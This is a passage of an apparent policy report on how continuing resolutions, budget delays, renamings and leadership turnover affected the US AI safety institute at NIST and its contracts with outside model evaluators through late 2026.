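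A long CR adds to this rush because it holds money back early in the year and leaves fewer months to spend the rest. Officials told GAO in the 2026 study that contracting offices may then be unable to issue and award everything in time, even with the money in hand. GAO's *Continuing Resolutions* (2009) gives several civilian examples from case studies of six agencies. The Veterans Health Administration often postponed one-off maintenance projects until its full-year money arrived, and in 2006 it committed $248 million of its $424 million maintenance budget in September, although GAO notes that CRs were not the only reason. After the FBI received extra money for mortgage fraud investigations in March 2009, one division had six weeks for planning that can normally take several months. Some officials said that when they run out of time for an important purchase, they buy something less important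 that they can get quickly.

Liebman and Mahoney did not compare years with long continuing resolutions (CRs) to years with short ones, so their figures can't show how much of the September surge is due to CRs. GAO's quarterly figures suggest that long CRs make the surge bigger, at least for weapons and research.

### Less competition and looser contracts

An agency can save time by shortening a competition or skipping it. The federal prison system's office for purchases above $100,000 told GAO in 2009 that the quality of competition suffers when a CR lasts longer than three or four months. GAO also reviewed 277 grants at an agency that funds programs for children and families. Applicants had an average of 11 more days to apply in years when the full-year law passed by the end of December than in years when it passed between January and March. Other factors may have contributed to the difference.

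Kasdin (2021), in *Continuing Costs*, tested whether longer CRs lead agencies to use sole-source and cost-reimbursement contracts, which he expected them to choose when short of time. An agency awards a sole-source contract without competition. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, it pays the supplier's expenses as they arise instead of a price fixed in advance. Kasdin used logistic regression, a method for estimating how the odds of a choice change with circumstances.

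Kasdin compared agencies whose annual appropriations expire on September 30 with agencies that have mandatory funding or can carry unspent money into the next year. If the rush to commit expiring money is the cause, long CRs should affect the first group more. He found that they did, and that the effect on that group grew as CRs got longer.

Comparing agencies with different kinds of funding is stronger than comparing long-CR years with short ones, because a government-wide change in contracting policy would probably affect both groups of agencies. But these agencies also buy different things, and their needs may have changed in different ways. Contract type is also an imperfect sign of waste. Cost reimbursement can be sensible for research of unpredictable difficulty, and a sole-source award may be right when only one laboratory has the necessary skills.

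### Paperwork and prices

All six agencies in GAO's 2009 study reported having to repeat work. One federal prison signed three contracts with the same optometrist between October and December 2007 because Congress kept extending the CR by a few weeks. The Veterans Health Administration estimated that each month under a CR cost its medical facilities more than $1 million in lost productivity. The FBI estimated that three of its offices spent over 600 hours managing the CR in 2009. The estimates are rough because none of the six agencies tracked the time or money.

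GAO's later *Federal Budget* (2022) covered three civilian programs: rental aid from the Agriculture Department, college grants from the Education Department and help with home energy bills from the Department of Health and Human Services. Officials described slower hiring, uncertainty and more paperwork, but all three programs kept running without major disruption. A special early release of money can give the energy program's grantees 90 percent of the previous year's funding at the start of the year. The three programs' experience suggests that a CR rarely stops an established program. But all three make much the same kind of payment every year, so they are a poor guide to how a CR affects the commissioning of new research.

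The evidence that CRs raise prices is weaker. Officials at Joint Base San Antonio gave GAO a list of 13 building projects that CRs had delayed in FY2024. The contracts cost $33.8 million in total, 66 percent more than the government's estimates. But inaccurate estimates could also explain the gap, and the list includes no on-time projects for comparison. Two of the 13 contracts cost less than estimated, one of them by 56 percent.

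The Navy's best-known figure is even less reliable. In 2017 the Navy secretary said CRs had cost the Navy about $4 billion since 2011. When the Congressional Research Service asked for the calculation, the Navy gave one that multiplied $26,000 per contract by 100,000 contracts to get $2.6 billion a year, and did not justify its assumptions. At that rate, the total would have passed $4 billion in less than two years.

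### How much applies to a small testing office

The September rush is probably weaker at NIST than at the Pentagon, because the money in NIST's research account does not expire. This makes NIST more like the agencies that Kasdin expected CRs to affect less. Liebman and Mahoney found that the Justice Department, which has special authority to carry over unused technology money, had a much smaller year-end surge in technology spending and no drop in quality. They caution that the quality result comes from one agency and few contracts. NIST managers may still want to use up their money by September, because a large unspent balance can make the next budget request look unnecessary.

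Several of the Pentagon's problems also have no real equivalent in AI testing, such as having to keep a production line running, losing bulk discounts on vehicles, or having to wait for the paving season. NIST can also draw on its whole research account to pay for a small order.

Late funding could still delay a testing office's contracts by months. NIST's 2025 competition for chemical and biological tests took 134 days from the invitation to bid to the awards. If NIST had started an identical competition on April 10, 2026, the day OMB released NIST's full-year funding, it would have made the awards on August 22. If it had received the funding and started on October 1, 2025, it would have made them on February 12. NIST could avoid much of this delay by running the competition during the CR, but its staff would have to do so without knowing the final budget.

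Delays also affect a small office more because it makes fewer purchases. The Pentagon can have hundreds of late contracts and still commit most of its research money by September. The US institute might place only one order a year for a particular kind of biological test, and if that order slips by six months, it has no new outside work on the subject for half the year. A shorter bidding period does more harm when few suppliers are qualified, because losing even one noticeably reduces the choice.

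The harm from a delay also depends on what the agency is buying. An aircraft part that arrives six months late usually still fits the aircraft, but an AI developer may release a new model in that time, so a late test may cover a system that many users have already stopped using. The defense studies measure how late the money or the contract was, which would understate the harm to an office that tests such fast-changing technology.

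## How much money did the US institute have each year, and when did it arrive?

NIST counts about $11 million for the US institute in FY2026, less than one percent of its budget that year. Its budget slides list no separate sum for the institute in FY2024 or FY2025, so tracking the institute's funding has to start with NIST's whole budget. That total is a poor guide because it moved by hundreds of millions of dollars from year to year, almost entirely due to outside projects that Congress added or left out.

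### Four budget years

The table shows the enacted amounts, in millions of dollars, that Gates and Szakal presented in March 2026. The last column shows the number of days from October 1 until the President signed a full-year funding law.

| Fiscal year | NIST total | Laboratory programs | Projects chosen by Congress | Full-year law signed | Wait from October 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,460.0 | 857.2 | 303.0 | March 9, 2024 | 160 days under CRs |
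| 2025 | 1,157.0 | 857.2 | 0 | March 15, 2025 | 165 days under CRs |
| 2026 | 1,847.1 | 843.9 | 663.2 | January 23, 2026 | 42 days in a lapse, 72 under a CR |
| 2027 | None yet | None yet | None yet | Not yet | CR runs 72 days, to December 11 |

The FY2025 law, a full-year CR, contained no projects of this kind for NIST and its sister agencies, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Their absence explains the whole $303 million drop in NIST's total that year. These projects returned in FY2026 and made up 96 percent of the $690.2 million increase. Most of the rest went to repairs and renovation at NIST's own facilities. The laboratory programs, which fund AI testing along with NIST's other research, lost $13.3 million.

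The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill* credits the law with $1.25 billion "to spur research advances" in AI and other fields, without making it obvious that about a third of that is project money. Congress did reject a proposed $150 million cut to NIST's research, as the committee says, but a company that took the record total as a sign of more testing contracts would have been misled.

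Funding for AI fared better than funding for most of NIST's research. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $51.0 million for all of the agency's AI work in FY2025 and $56.0 million in FY2026. NIST funded this increase, and larger ones in quantum science and biotechnology, mainly by cutting its core measurement programs from $388.8 million to $332.0 million.

### Money left over in FY2025

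The $51.0 million is an upper limit on what the institute could have received from NIST's regular AI budget in FY2025, since that money also had to cover NIST's other AI research. By the end of September 2025, NIST had committed $38.2 million of it, or 75 percent. NIST committed about 97 percent of the money for each of the two programs that share a budget heading with AI, quantum science and biotechnology.

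NIST's submission gives no reason for the shortfall. The full-year law came in mid-March, which left six and a half months to sign contracts and hire people, but quantum science and biotechnology had the same amount of time, so something more specific to AI probably slowed the spending. It could have been trouble hiring, the change in the administration's priorities, or the extra approvals that NIST warned bidders about in its chemical and biological testing competition. A shortage of appropriated money was not the main limit on NIST's AI work as a whole that year, but the institute itself could still have been short if most of the unspent money belonged to other AI projects.

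NIST kept the leftover money because funds in its research account don't expire. For FY2026, NIST planned to commit $70.0 million to AI, $14.0 million more than Congress had appropriated for it that year. The difference presumably came from earlier years, and it is larger than the institute's whole budget. Across the whole account, NIST carried $81.0 million into FY2026. If the $14.0 million was part of that balance, AI had about 17 percent of the carried-over money, although it had received only 6 percent of the previous year's appropriation.

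This makes the budget delay in the autumn of 2025 look less damaging to AI testing. NIST had older AI money and could legally have used it while Congress argued over the new budget, if OMB had released it. The published figures don't separate the institute's share of that money from the share for the rest of NIST's AI program.

The institute also appears to have received money outside the yearly budget cycle, through the $5.7 million AI safety transfer from the Technology Modernization Fund. NIST lists a FY2025 transfer of $4.3 million "for IT modernization" from the General Services Administration, which manages that fund, but names neither the fund nor the project. The $4.3 million is probably part of the $5.7 million, with the other $1.4 million arriving in a different year, but the descriptions are too brief to be sure. Even $4.3 million is almost 40 percent of what NIST counts for the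 institute in FY2026.

### From a proposed cut to a new law

For FY2026, the President proposed $831.9 million for NIST, 28 percent less than the year before. MeriTalk reported that a House subcommittee approved $1.28 billion, nearly $123 million more than in FY2025. Congress had not approved any FY2026 funding for NIST by October 1, 2025, so the agency went 42 days without new money. The continuing resolution of November 12 then funded it through January 30 at roughly the FY2025 rate.

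House and Senate negotiators published a compromise bill on January 5, 2026. The House passed it 397–28 on January 8 and the Senate passed it 82–15 on January 15, according to Federal Budget IQ. President Trump signed it on January 23, a week before the continuing resolution was due to expire, so NIST avoided the partial funding lapse that began on January 31.

The law saved NIST's laboratories from the President's cut but gave them $843.9 million, slightly less than the $857.2 million a full-year CR at the old rate would have provided. The institute's gain from the law was an instruction about AI, which a simple extension of the previous year's budget would not have contained.

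### A ceiling of $10 million

That instruction is in the joint explanatory statement, in which congressional negotiators tell agencies how to divide the money in a bill. NIST was to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement science. Of this, "up to $10,000,000" was for expanding NIST's AI work through CAISI, as the US institute was then called.

The $55 million is a minimum and the $10 million is a maximum. NIST would have followed both instructions if it had given CAISI $2 million and spent $53 million on AI research elsewhere in the agency. If it had given CAISI the full $10 million but spent only $40 million on other AI work, it would have fallen $5 million short of the minimum. Congress therefore protected funding for NIST's AI program as a whole but let NIST's managers, and the officials above them who review its budget, decide the institute's share.

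The law did limit those managers somewhat. According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies had to follow the directions in the statement and could not cut a program listed there without the appropriations committees' approval. That rule is much easier to apply to the $55 million than to an amount with no minimum. The $10 million was also for "research, standards, and testing", so salaries and computing could use up much of it before the institute hired any outside evaluators.

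People who follow the institute closely sometimes omit that the $10 million was a maximum. In an April 2026 letter to House appropriators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and 25 other organizations wrote that Congress had "allocated" $10 million to CAISI. A supplier who relied on that wording would have thought the full amount was guaranteed.

NIST seems to have given the institute at least as much as Congress allowed for. Its FY2027 budget documents list the institute's base as $11 million. They don't explain the extra $1 million, but NIST's whole AI budget for FY2026 was $56.0 million, also $1 million above the figure in the explanatory statement. The simplest explanation is that NIST added $1 million to its AI work beyond the required minimum and gave it to the institute. If so, NIST could argue that it had kept to the ceiling, which applied only to the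 $55 million. The $11 million may instead include existing support for the institute that NIST did not count as "expansion".

### When the FY2026 money arrived

NIST could not freely spend the year's money as soon as the President signed the law in January. The law required agencies to submit spend plans within 45 days, which made NIST's due on March 9. Gates and Szakal do not say when the executive branch finished reviewing the plan or how much money it held back, so OMB's releases are a better measure of the delay. OMB approved the money for the full year on April 10, 77 days after the signing and 191 days into the fiscal year.

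NIST had money during those 77 days. If OMB calculated the automatic release on the whole research account, it would have been about $103 million for the first 30 days and about $51 million for each 15-day extension. A $2 million testing order would have been a small fraction of either amount. If anything stood in the way of such an order, it was OMB's limit on what agencies could use this early money for.

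The 77 days are best read as the longest the spend plan review could have delayed the account's full-year funding. The review overlapped with the partial releases, but OMB's letters and its April release don't link the two. NIST's managers may have held individual projects for longer while they waited for a decision on the plan, but those delays wouldn't appear in the slides or OMB's letters.

The wait also didn't stop NIST from preparing purchases. Its market research on model hosting, for example, continued until March 16.

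Congress finished the FY2026 budget about seven weeks earlier in the year than either of the previous two, but NIST lost that advantage while it waited for OMB to release the money. April 10 was later in the year than the dates when the President signed the FY2024 and FY2025 laws, although OMB also had to release the money after signing in those years.

### The request for FY2027

In April 2026, the administration asked Congress to more than double the institute's budget and to cut funding for NIST's laboratory programs by $114.7 million, to $729.2 million. AI was the only NIST program for which the President requested an increase, and all of the increase was for CAISI.

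NIST has published two figures for CAISI's proposed budget. In June, Gates and Szakal's slides showed it rising by $17.0 million, from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. NIST's submission to Congress gave an increase of $16 million, from $11 million to $27 million. The difference comes mostly from a $947,000 inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work. That adjustment is part of a $17.0 million rise in NIST's AI budget, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million. The submission leaves it out of CAISI's increase, while the slides apparently include it.

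The submission is more useful to outside evaluators than the slides because it breaks the increase down by type of cost.

| Planned use of the FY2027 increase | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits for new staff | 5.1 |
| Research and development contracts | 3.0 |
| Other services from suppliers outside government | 2.1 |
| Communications, utilities and similar charges | 1.9 |
| Equipment | 1.8 |
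| Grants | 0.8 |
| Everything else | 1.3 |

The two lines for contracts and outside services total $5.1 million, slightly less than a third of the increase. Evaluators could not expect all of it, since the same lines might cover software support or other services unrelated to testing. Still, $5.1 million is substantial for this market. Each agreement from NIST's 2025 competition for chemical and biological tests had a $3 million ceiling, and funded orders can be far smaller.

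NIST planned to spend $11 million of the increase on rapid tests of American and foreign models, and $5 million on research and published evaluations of frontier models. It would add 34 positions, but budgeted for only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year because hiring takes time. With the increase, NIST expected to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and 12 a year by 2029 instead of five.

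The agency made these forecasts in a document written to win funding, so it may have overstated the difference. Congress can check the forecasts later, whereas most discussions of the institute's budget have given it nothing to check.

### What Congress has proposed

The House and Senate both want to give NIST more in total than the President requested, but not necessarily more for its laboratories.

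| Millions of dollars | FY2026 law | FY2027 request | FY2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programs | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Projects chosen by Congress | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| All of NIST | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

The House bill gives the laboratories $3.8 million less than even the President's request. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* puts the cut from FY2026 at $119 million. Most of the money the House added to the request is for projects and for a small-manufacturer assistance program that the President wanted to end. The House bill could still fund the institute's increase in full, but NIST would have to take the money from other research.

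The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked the same House committee to raise funding for NIST and CAISI above the FY2026 level, without naming an amount. Its signers included universities, the software company Workday, and several research groups. One of these, FAR.AI, tests models itself and so might benefit from a larger outside budget. Three weeks after the letter, on May 13, the House Appropriations Committee approved its bill 32–28, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. The appeal failed in the House for NIST's laboratories as a whole.

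The Senate was slower than the House. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is dated November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year it would fund. The committee's summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and mentions AI as a priority, but gives no figure for the institute. If the Senate matched the House on manufacturing and construction, about $800 million would remain for research, which would be better for the laboratories than the House bill unless projects took up much of it.

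Senators also want more control over how agencies spend their money after a budget becomes law. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes new or stronger reporting requirements, including on spend plans, in response to agencies that delayed, redirected or failed to spend their money. The foundation campaigns for research funding and openly criticizes the administration. Its concern is consistent with what happened to NIST's account in early 2026, but while more reporting would reveal a delay sooner, it might not shorten it.

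In June, the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the institute in law and authorize funding for it, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorization permits funding but doesn't provide it, so even if the bill passes, the institute will get no money from it until Congress also provides an appropriation.

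### The December 11 deadline

Congress avoided a funding lapse this October by passing a continuing resolution early. The House passed it on September 1, a month before the fiscal year began, according to ABC News' *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections* (2026). As of early December, neither chamber has finished the regular spending bills, and the resolution expires on December 11.

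Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, said in November that he wasn't hearing anyone talk about finishing the regular bills now, Trapnell reported. Rounds expected a CR lasting until February or March, perhaps with some exceptions. If Congress passes nothing in time, the government will have its third funding lapse of 2026. It would be the first to affect NIST, which already had full-year funding during the earlier two.

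Another CR would help most of NIST's laboratories in the short run, because it would continue a rate well above both the President's request and the House bill. But the institute is the one part of NIST with a large increase pending, and it wouldn't receive that increase under a CR without an exception. At the FY2026 rate, the institute's proportional share through December 11 is about $2.2 million, compared with $5.5 million at the rate the President requested. By March 31 the gap would grow to $8.5 million. NIST can give the institute more of the account early, but it would have to take the money from laboratories that may face a cut in the spring.

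Money left from earlier years may not help as much as it did a year ago. NIST planned to commit everything in its research account during FY2026, including the $14.0 million in extra AI money. Such plans often fall short, and NIST may well have entered October 2026 with some of that money unspent. If it did not, the institute has to get through the winter on its share of the CR.

The administration could also fail to get the increase this year. If Congress passes a full-year continuing resolution, as it did for FY2025, and makes no exception for the institute, the budget would stay at about $11 million through September 2027. In that case, NIST forecasts four published reports on frontier models for the year.

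## What did the renamings and staff changes do to the US institute as a customer?

The US institute has changed its name twice since February 2025 and has lost three directors, one of them within days. Neither renaming canceled an agreement with a supplier. The departures are a more likely cause of delay, because an evaluator depends on particular people to explain the work, accept it and get the next order approved. But press accounts of the turnover don't identify any contract that stalled because of it.

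### The threat of dismissals in February 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's first director, announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving. Laurie Locascio, the director of AISI's parent agency, NIST, had stepped down at the start of the year, so neither organization had a permanent head. On February 19, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people and that the cuts would leave AISI "gutted".

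The 497 planned dismissals were spread across NIST and amounted to about one in seven of its roughly 3,400 employees. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the program that supports semiconductor manufacturing and research. The plan targeted employees on probation, which typically lasts a year in federal agencies. Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that AISI was badly exposed because it was so new that most of its staff were still on probation.

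Commentators soon exaggerated the number. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) ends by discussing the loss of "500 AI experts", although many of the people on the list worked on semiconductors.

A week later the institute's prospects looked better. Axios reported on February 27 that layoffs had begun in Commerce's semiconductor program and its international trade office, but that technical staff, including everyone at AISI, might keep their jobs. The institute was still studying national security risks with AI developers, and no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments. Several Republican senators had also objected to deep cuts at NIST. Axios gave no count of actual dismissals at AISI, so the 497 figure is almost no help in estimating how many people the institute lost.

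The threat of dismissals could have done damage even if few followed. Frazier argued that AI specialists who had considered government jobs might reconsider because the jobs no longer looked secure. An office that can't recruit specialists also has trouble buying from them, because government staff have to write the technical requirements and judge the bids. This may partly explain why NIST committed only three quarters of its AI money in FY2025, but its budget documents don't explain the shortfall.

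### What changed when AISI became CAISI

The June 2025 change came with a new mission statement, but most of the testing work remained. The table compares the two missions as Nextgov described them.

| Area | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Assessing and reducing the risks of models | Testing continues, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| AI developers | Voluntary agreements, including with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements continue |
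| AI-generated content | Watermarking, to separate synthetic from real material | Not among the listed tasks |
| Foreign governments | Cooperation with allies, partly on fair conditions for companies | Opposing foreign rules that burden American technology |

CAISI also had to help other agencies choose proper ways to test AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past, complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said. But as he described it, CAISI would still evaluate commercial models and check that they met national security standards.

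The effect on an evaluator depended on its specialty. A laboratory that wrote biological test questions still had a customer, probably a more committed one. A company that detected synthetic images had less reason to expect an order from the institute, although NIST could still have paid for that work from another part of its AI budget. Leaving watermarking out of a mission statement doesn't prove that anyone ended a project on it.

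The institute was renamed while NIST was taking bids for its chemical and biological tests. Those tests remained part of the institute's mission, and NIST made the awards in August.

### A director for four days and another for three months

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, then replaced him almost at once. Accounts of how that happened conflict. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Commerce selected Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

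The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported that Burns started work on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. Its anonymous sources said officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. If the Post is right, the White House was already overruling Commerce on who ran the institute half a year before it tried to bring the institute's senior staff closer.

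Fall had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had later been a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He held the job for about three months. Commerce confirmed his resignation on July 20, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting director of CAISI, and a department spokesperson said he would "continue to oversee" the center, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

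*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) gives a calmer account of Fall's exit. A department official indicated that Commerce had always meant the appointment to be temporary, and Raman had already spent weeks assessing candidates for the permanent job. Commerce expected to name someone in the coming weeks. As of November 8, the institute still had no permanent director, 111 days after Fall resigned.

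The leadership changes came at a bad time for purchasing. OMB had released NIST's full-year money on April 10, less than two weeks before Fall replaced Burns. If the department's account is accurate, CAISI then had temporary leaders for the rest of the fiscal year, when NIST was most free to spend. NIST had planned to award its model-hosting contract by the end of June. A temporary director can approve a purchase but may be reluctant to commit a successor to a large new program.

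Raman's double role could have helped the institute's staff. As head of NIST, he already had authority over the agency's budget and priorities, so their requests had one fewer manager to pass through. But he also runs the rest of NIST, and may have had little time for a testing order worth a few hundred thousand dollars.

### The halt in published reports

The institute also stopped publishing its safety assessments of particular AI systems. Members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support. OpenAI has its own interests here, since the institute tests its models, but its lobbying suggests it expected the institute to survive.

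The institute could have kept running tests during the halt and passed the results to other agencies or to the developers. An evaluator with a funded order would still be owed payment for work that met its terms, whether or not the results were published. But evaluators deciding whether to bid learn less about what the institute tests and how it uses outside work. Evaluators may also lose public credit that would help them win other customers.

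On November 24 the institute resumed publishing with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), in which it asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, which is how much a model improves what people can do compared with working without it. The comment period runs for 90 days, until February 22. Neither this guidance nor the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI wrote with the institute ends the halt in reports on how individual models performed, because the guidance is advice on how to run tests and the benchmark is a set of questions.

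The draft could matter more to evaluators than another model report. If NIST later builds the guidance into its solicitations, firms that measure uplift differently will have to change their methods or explain why theirs are better. Commenting now takes little effort and gives them a way to influence what a future customer asks for.

### What the "Super Intelligence" order did to contracts

The second renaming followed from a government-wide order on terminology that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. By the next afternoon, NIST had changed the title of its *Super intelligence* page, first published in 2017. News outlets were calling the institute CAISSI by October 12.

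The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that Executive Order 14434 directs agencies to use "Super Intelligence" (SI) in future letters, websites, reports and other material that isn't law. Existing contracts and grants stay the same unless an agency changes them later. For now, the new term covers the same machine-based systems as the legal definition of AI, so an evaluator with a 2025 agreement to test "AI" can accept an order to test "SI" without wondering whether it covers a different technology.

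That could change, because the order directs the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a new legal definition of super intelligence and possible changes to the definition of AI. Wiley suggests these changes could extend to the laws authorizing NIST's AI standards work. A narrower definition might cause disputes about what the institute may buy, but only if Congress enacted it.

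Until then the main problem is confusion. Wiley expects the new term to spread to solicitations, while Giella (2026) found in December that some agencies still use the old one (*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A supplier that searches federal notices only for "artificial intelligence" could miss a chance to bid. This is a nuisance for a small evaluator without a sales department, but searching for both terms solves it.

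### Closer ties to the White House

The latest planned change would move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to an October 12 Reuters story that cited the news site The Information. They would report to Kratsios, who also heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to the White House.

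Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which sounded like a looser arrangement than the one a month earlier. ABC News published the story on November 8. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the institute.

In November the White House fired Cairncross, one of the two planned supervisors, and chose the Pentagon's chief information officer to replace him, according to *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In October, Trump had also put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating the government's AI work and had announced a new body, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). An evaluator could now reasonably think that Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios,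 Clayton or the new cyber director sets CAISSI's priorities.

Critics fear that political appointees will influence the institute's findings. They told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress results to please the technology industry, even on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Others expect closeness to the President to raise the institute's standing and perhaps its budget, which is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

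Neither prediction has much evidence behind it yet. The halt in publishing fits the critics' fears, but Congress was asking about it two months before the reported plan to move the three officials. White House officials had been helping to manage the institute since about April, so they could have ordered the halt. The loss of two directors in three months or a decision by Commerce could also have caused it. No one has publicly identified a finding that the White House changed.

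In April, at about the time Lutnick brought in the two officials, the President asked Congress to more than double the institute's budget. Budget requests take many months to prepare, so the new arrangement is unlikely to have led to this one. A better test of its effect on funding will be whether the White House fights for the increase in this winter's negotiations. AI testing is not among the priorities reported so far for the next stopgap law.

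Evaluators have a particular stake in this dispute. A White House sponsor might get a delayed order approved in a day. But an evaluator's business also depends on its reputation for independence, and it may not want its name on a test whose results officials could rewrite or suppress.

### How a reorganization can stall a contract

A federal contractor's agreement is with the United States, which acts through a contracting officer with written authority to sign. So an agreement made under the name CAISI still binds the government after the change to CAISSI. Moving an office within the government doesn't cancel its contracts either, although someone may have to amend the paperwork to show who now administers them and where to send invoices.

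The contracting officer is rarely an expert on biology or language models, so a technical manager usually answers the evaluator's questions, checks the work and advises the officer on whether to accept it. If the manager leaves, the evaluator keeps its right to payment and the contracting officer can appoint someone else, but the replacement has to learn the project first. Suppose an evaluator has delivered half of a 400-question test of laboratory knowledge when the only government virologist on the project resigns. The evaluator could continue writing questions, but a new manager might want to revisit the difficulty level or reject choices that the virologist had approved only by telephone.

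The Associated Press says in general terms that the institute has "experienced departures". Three directors certainly left, but none is known to have been the technical manager on an evaluation contract. It is plausible, but not established, that an order was delayed because its manager had left.

When an agency's mission changes, the contracting officer may alter details within the general scope of an existing contract, and the supplier can ask for more money if the change raises its costs. Replacing a study of watermarks with one on nerve agents would go well beyond that scope, so the agency would normally need a new purchase. The institute's mission changed in June 2025, but there is no public sign that NIST rewrote an evaluation contract as a result.

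Uncertainty about approvals is more likely to delay new orders than work already under way. Each order under the 2025 chemical and biological agreements needs its own approval, and a manager may prefer to wait if two White House offices and the head of NIST all expect a say in the decision. The reported coordination problems between Commerce and the White House are the best evidence of such a bottleneck. But the account came from one unnamed official, who didn't mention purchasing and had a reason to stress the problems, since the official was explaining why the institute's leaders should move.

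An evaluator who does extra work at the request of a White House official, or even a senior CAISI scientist, may not get paid for it. Kratsios, for example, may influence what the institute tests, but his job doesn't give him the power to change a NIST contract. The safe course is to ask NIST's contracting officer to confirm any change in writing before starting the work.

### Would a law protect the institute?

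AISI was created without a statute, which made it easy to rename. In 2024 Congress considered a bill to establish it in law, but Senator Ted Cruz killed the bill because he thought it would help the Biden administration regulate AI too heavily, according to Axios. In early 2025 the bill's sponsor, Senator Todd Young, was willing to change the institute's name to win support, but was waiting to see what the new administration wanted.

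The House came closer in 2026, when its science committee voted unanimously on June 25 for Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, Roll Call reported. The bill would write the institute into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the abbreviation CAISI. It would authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 through FY2032. That is about twice what the institute had in FY2026, but less than the President requested for FY2027.

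Obernolte himself called the amount "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill. Obernolte withdrew another amendment that would have removed a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. If the cap stays and limits hiring, the center may have to buy more outside expertise. That would benefit evaluators, but the center would have fewer people to manage their contracts.

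The committee left the funding level to be decided before the full House votes. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Obernolte is also working with Representative Lori Trahan on a broader draft that would combine the center with limits on state AI laws. Those limits are far more divisive than the center, so a combined bill could be harder to pass.

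A statute would give the institute some protection. A commerce secretary could no longer abolish or rename it alone, and would have to carry out any duties Congress made mandatory. Had a statute been in place this autumn, the institute would probably have kept its name, because the order on super intelligence doesn't apply to terms that Congress has put into law. Evaluators could also be more confident that the institute would still exist in the second or third year of an agreement.

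Establishing the center by law would not have prevented most of the disruption since 2025. Congress established NIST by law, yet it spent part of that year without a permanent director while its staff waited to hear about 497 dismissals. Congress also created the post of National Cyber Director, and the White House has just fired the man who held it. A statutory center could still have an acting director for months, lose its technical managers, or run out of money in a funding lapse.

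If Congress passed the bill this winter while the government was still on a continuing resolution, the ban on new starts could also delay any new duties the bill gave the center.

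## Which US evaluation contracts were delayed, canceled or carried through?

Since late 2024, NIST has publicly looked for outside help with AI testing at least five times. Two of those searches seem to have led to funded orders, under which NIST had committed about $1.15 million by December 2025. The other three have no known result, and none of the five is known to have been canceled. NIST's notices show one clear delay, which the budget probably did not cause. In the competition for chemical and biological tests, NIST pushed the bidding deadline back by 55 days.

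| Purchase | Market research closed | Latest known step | Money committed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological tests | Nov 13, 2024 | Order to SecureBio, Oct 17, 2025 | $331,800 | Carried through after a delay |
| Cyber tests | Jan 31, 2025 | Order to Analygence, starting Sept 1, 2025 | $813,700 | Probably carried through |
| Tests of AI research skills | Mar 15, 2025 | Market research | None known | Unknown |
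| Test datasets | Oct 10, 2025 | Market research | None known | Unknown |
| Model hosting | Mar 16, 2026 | Market research | None known | Unknown |

Scale AI's research agreement with the institute isn't in the table because the government doesn't pay for that work.

### Chemical and biological tests

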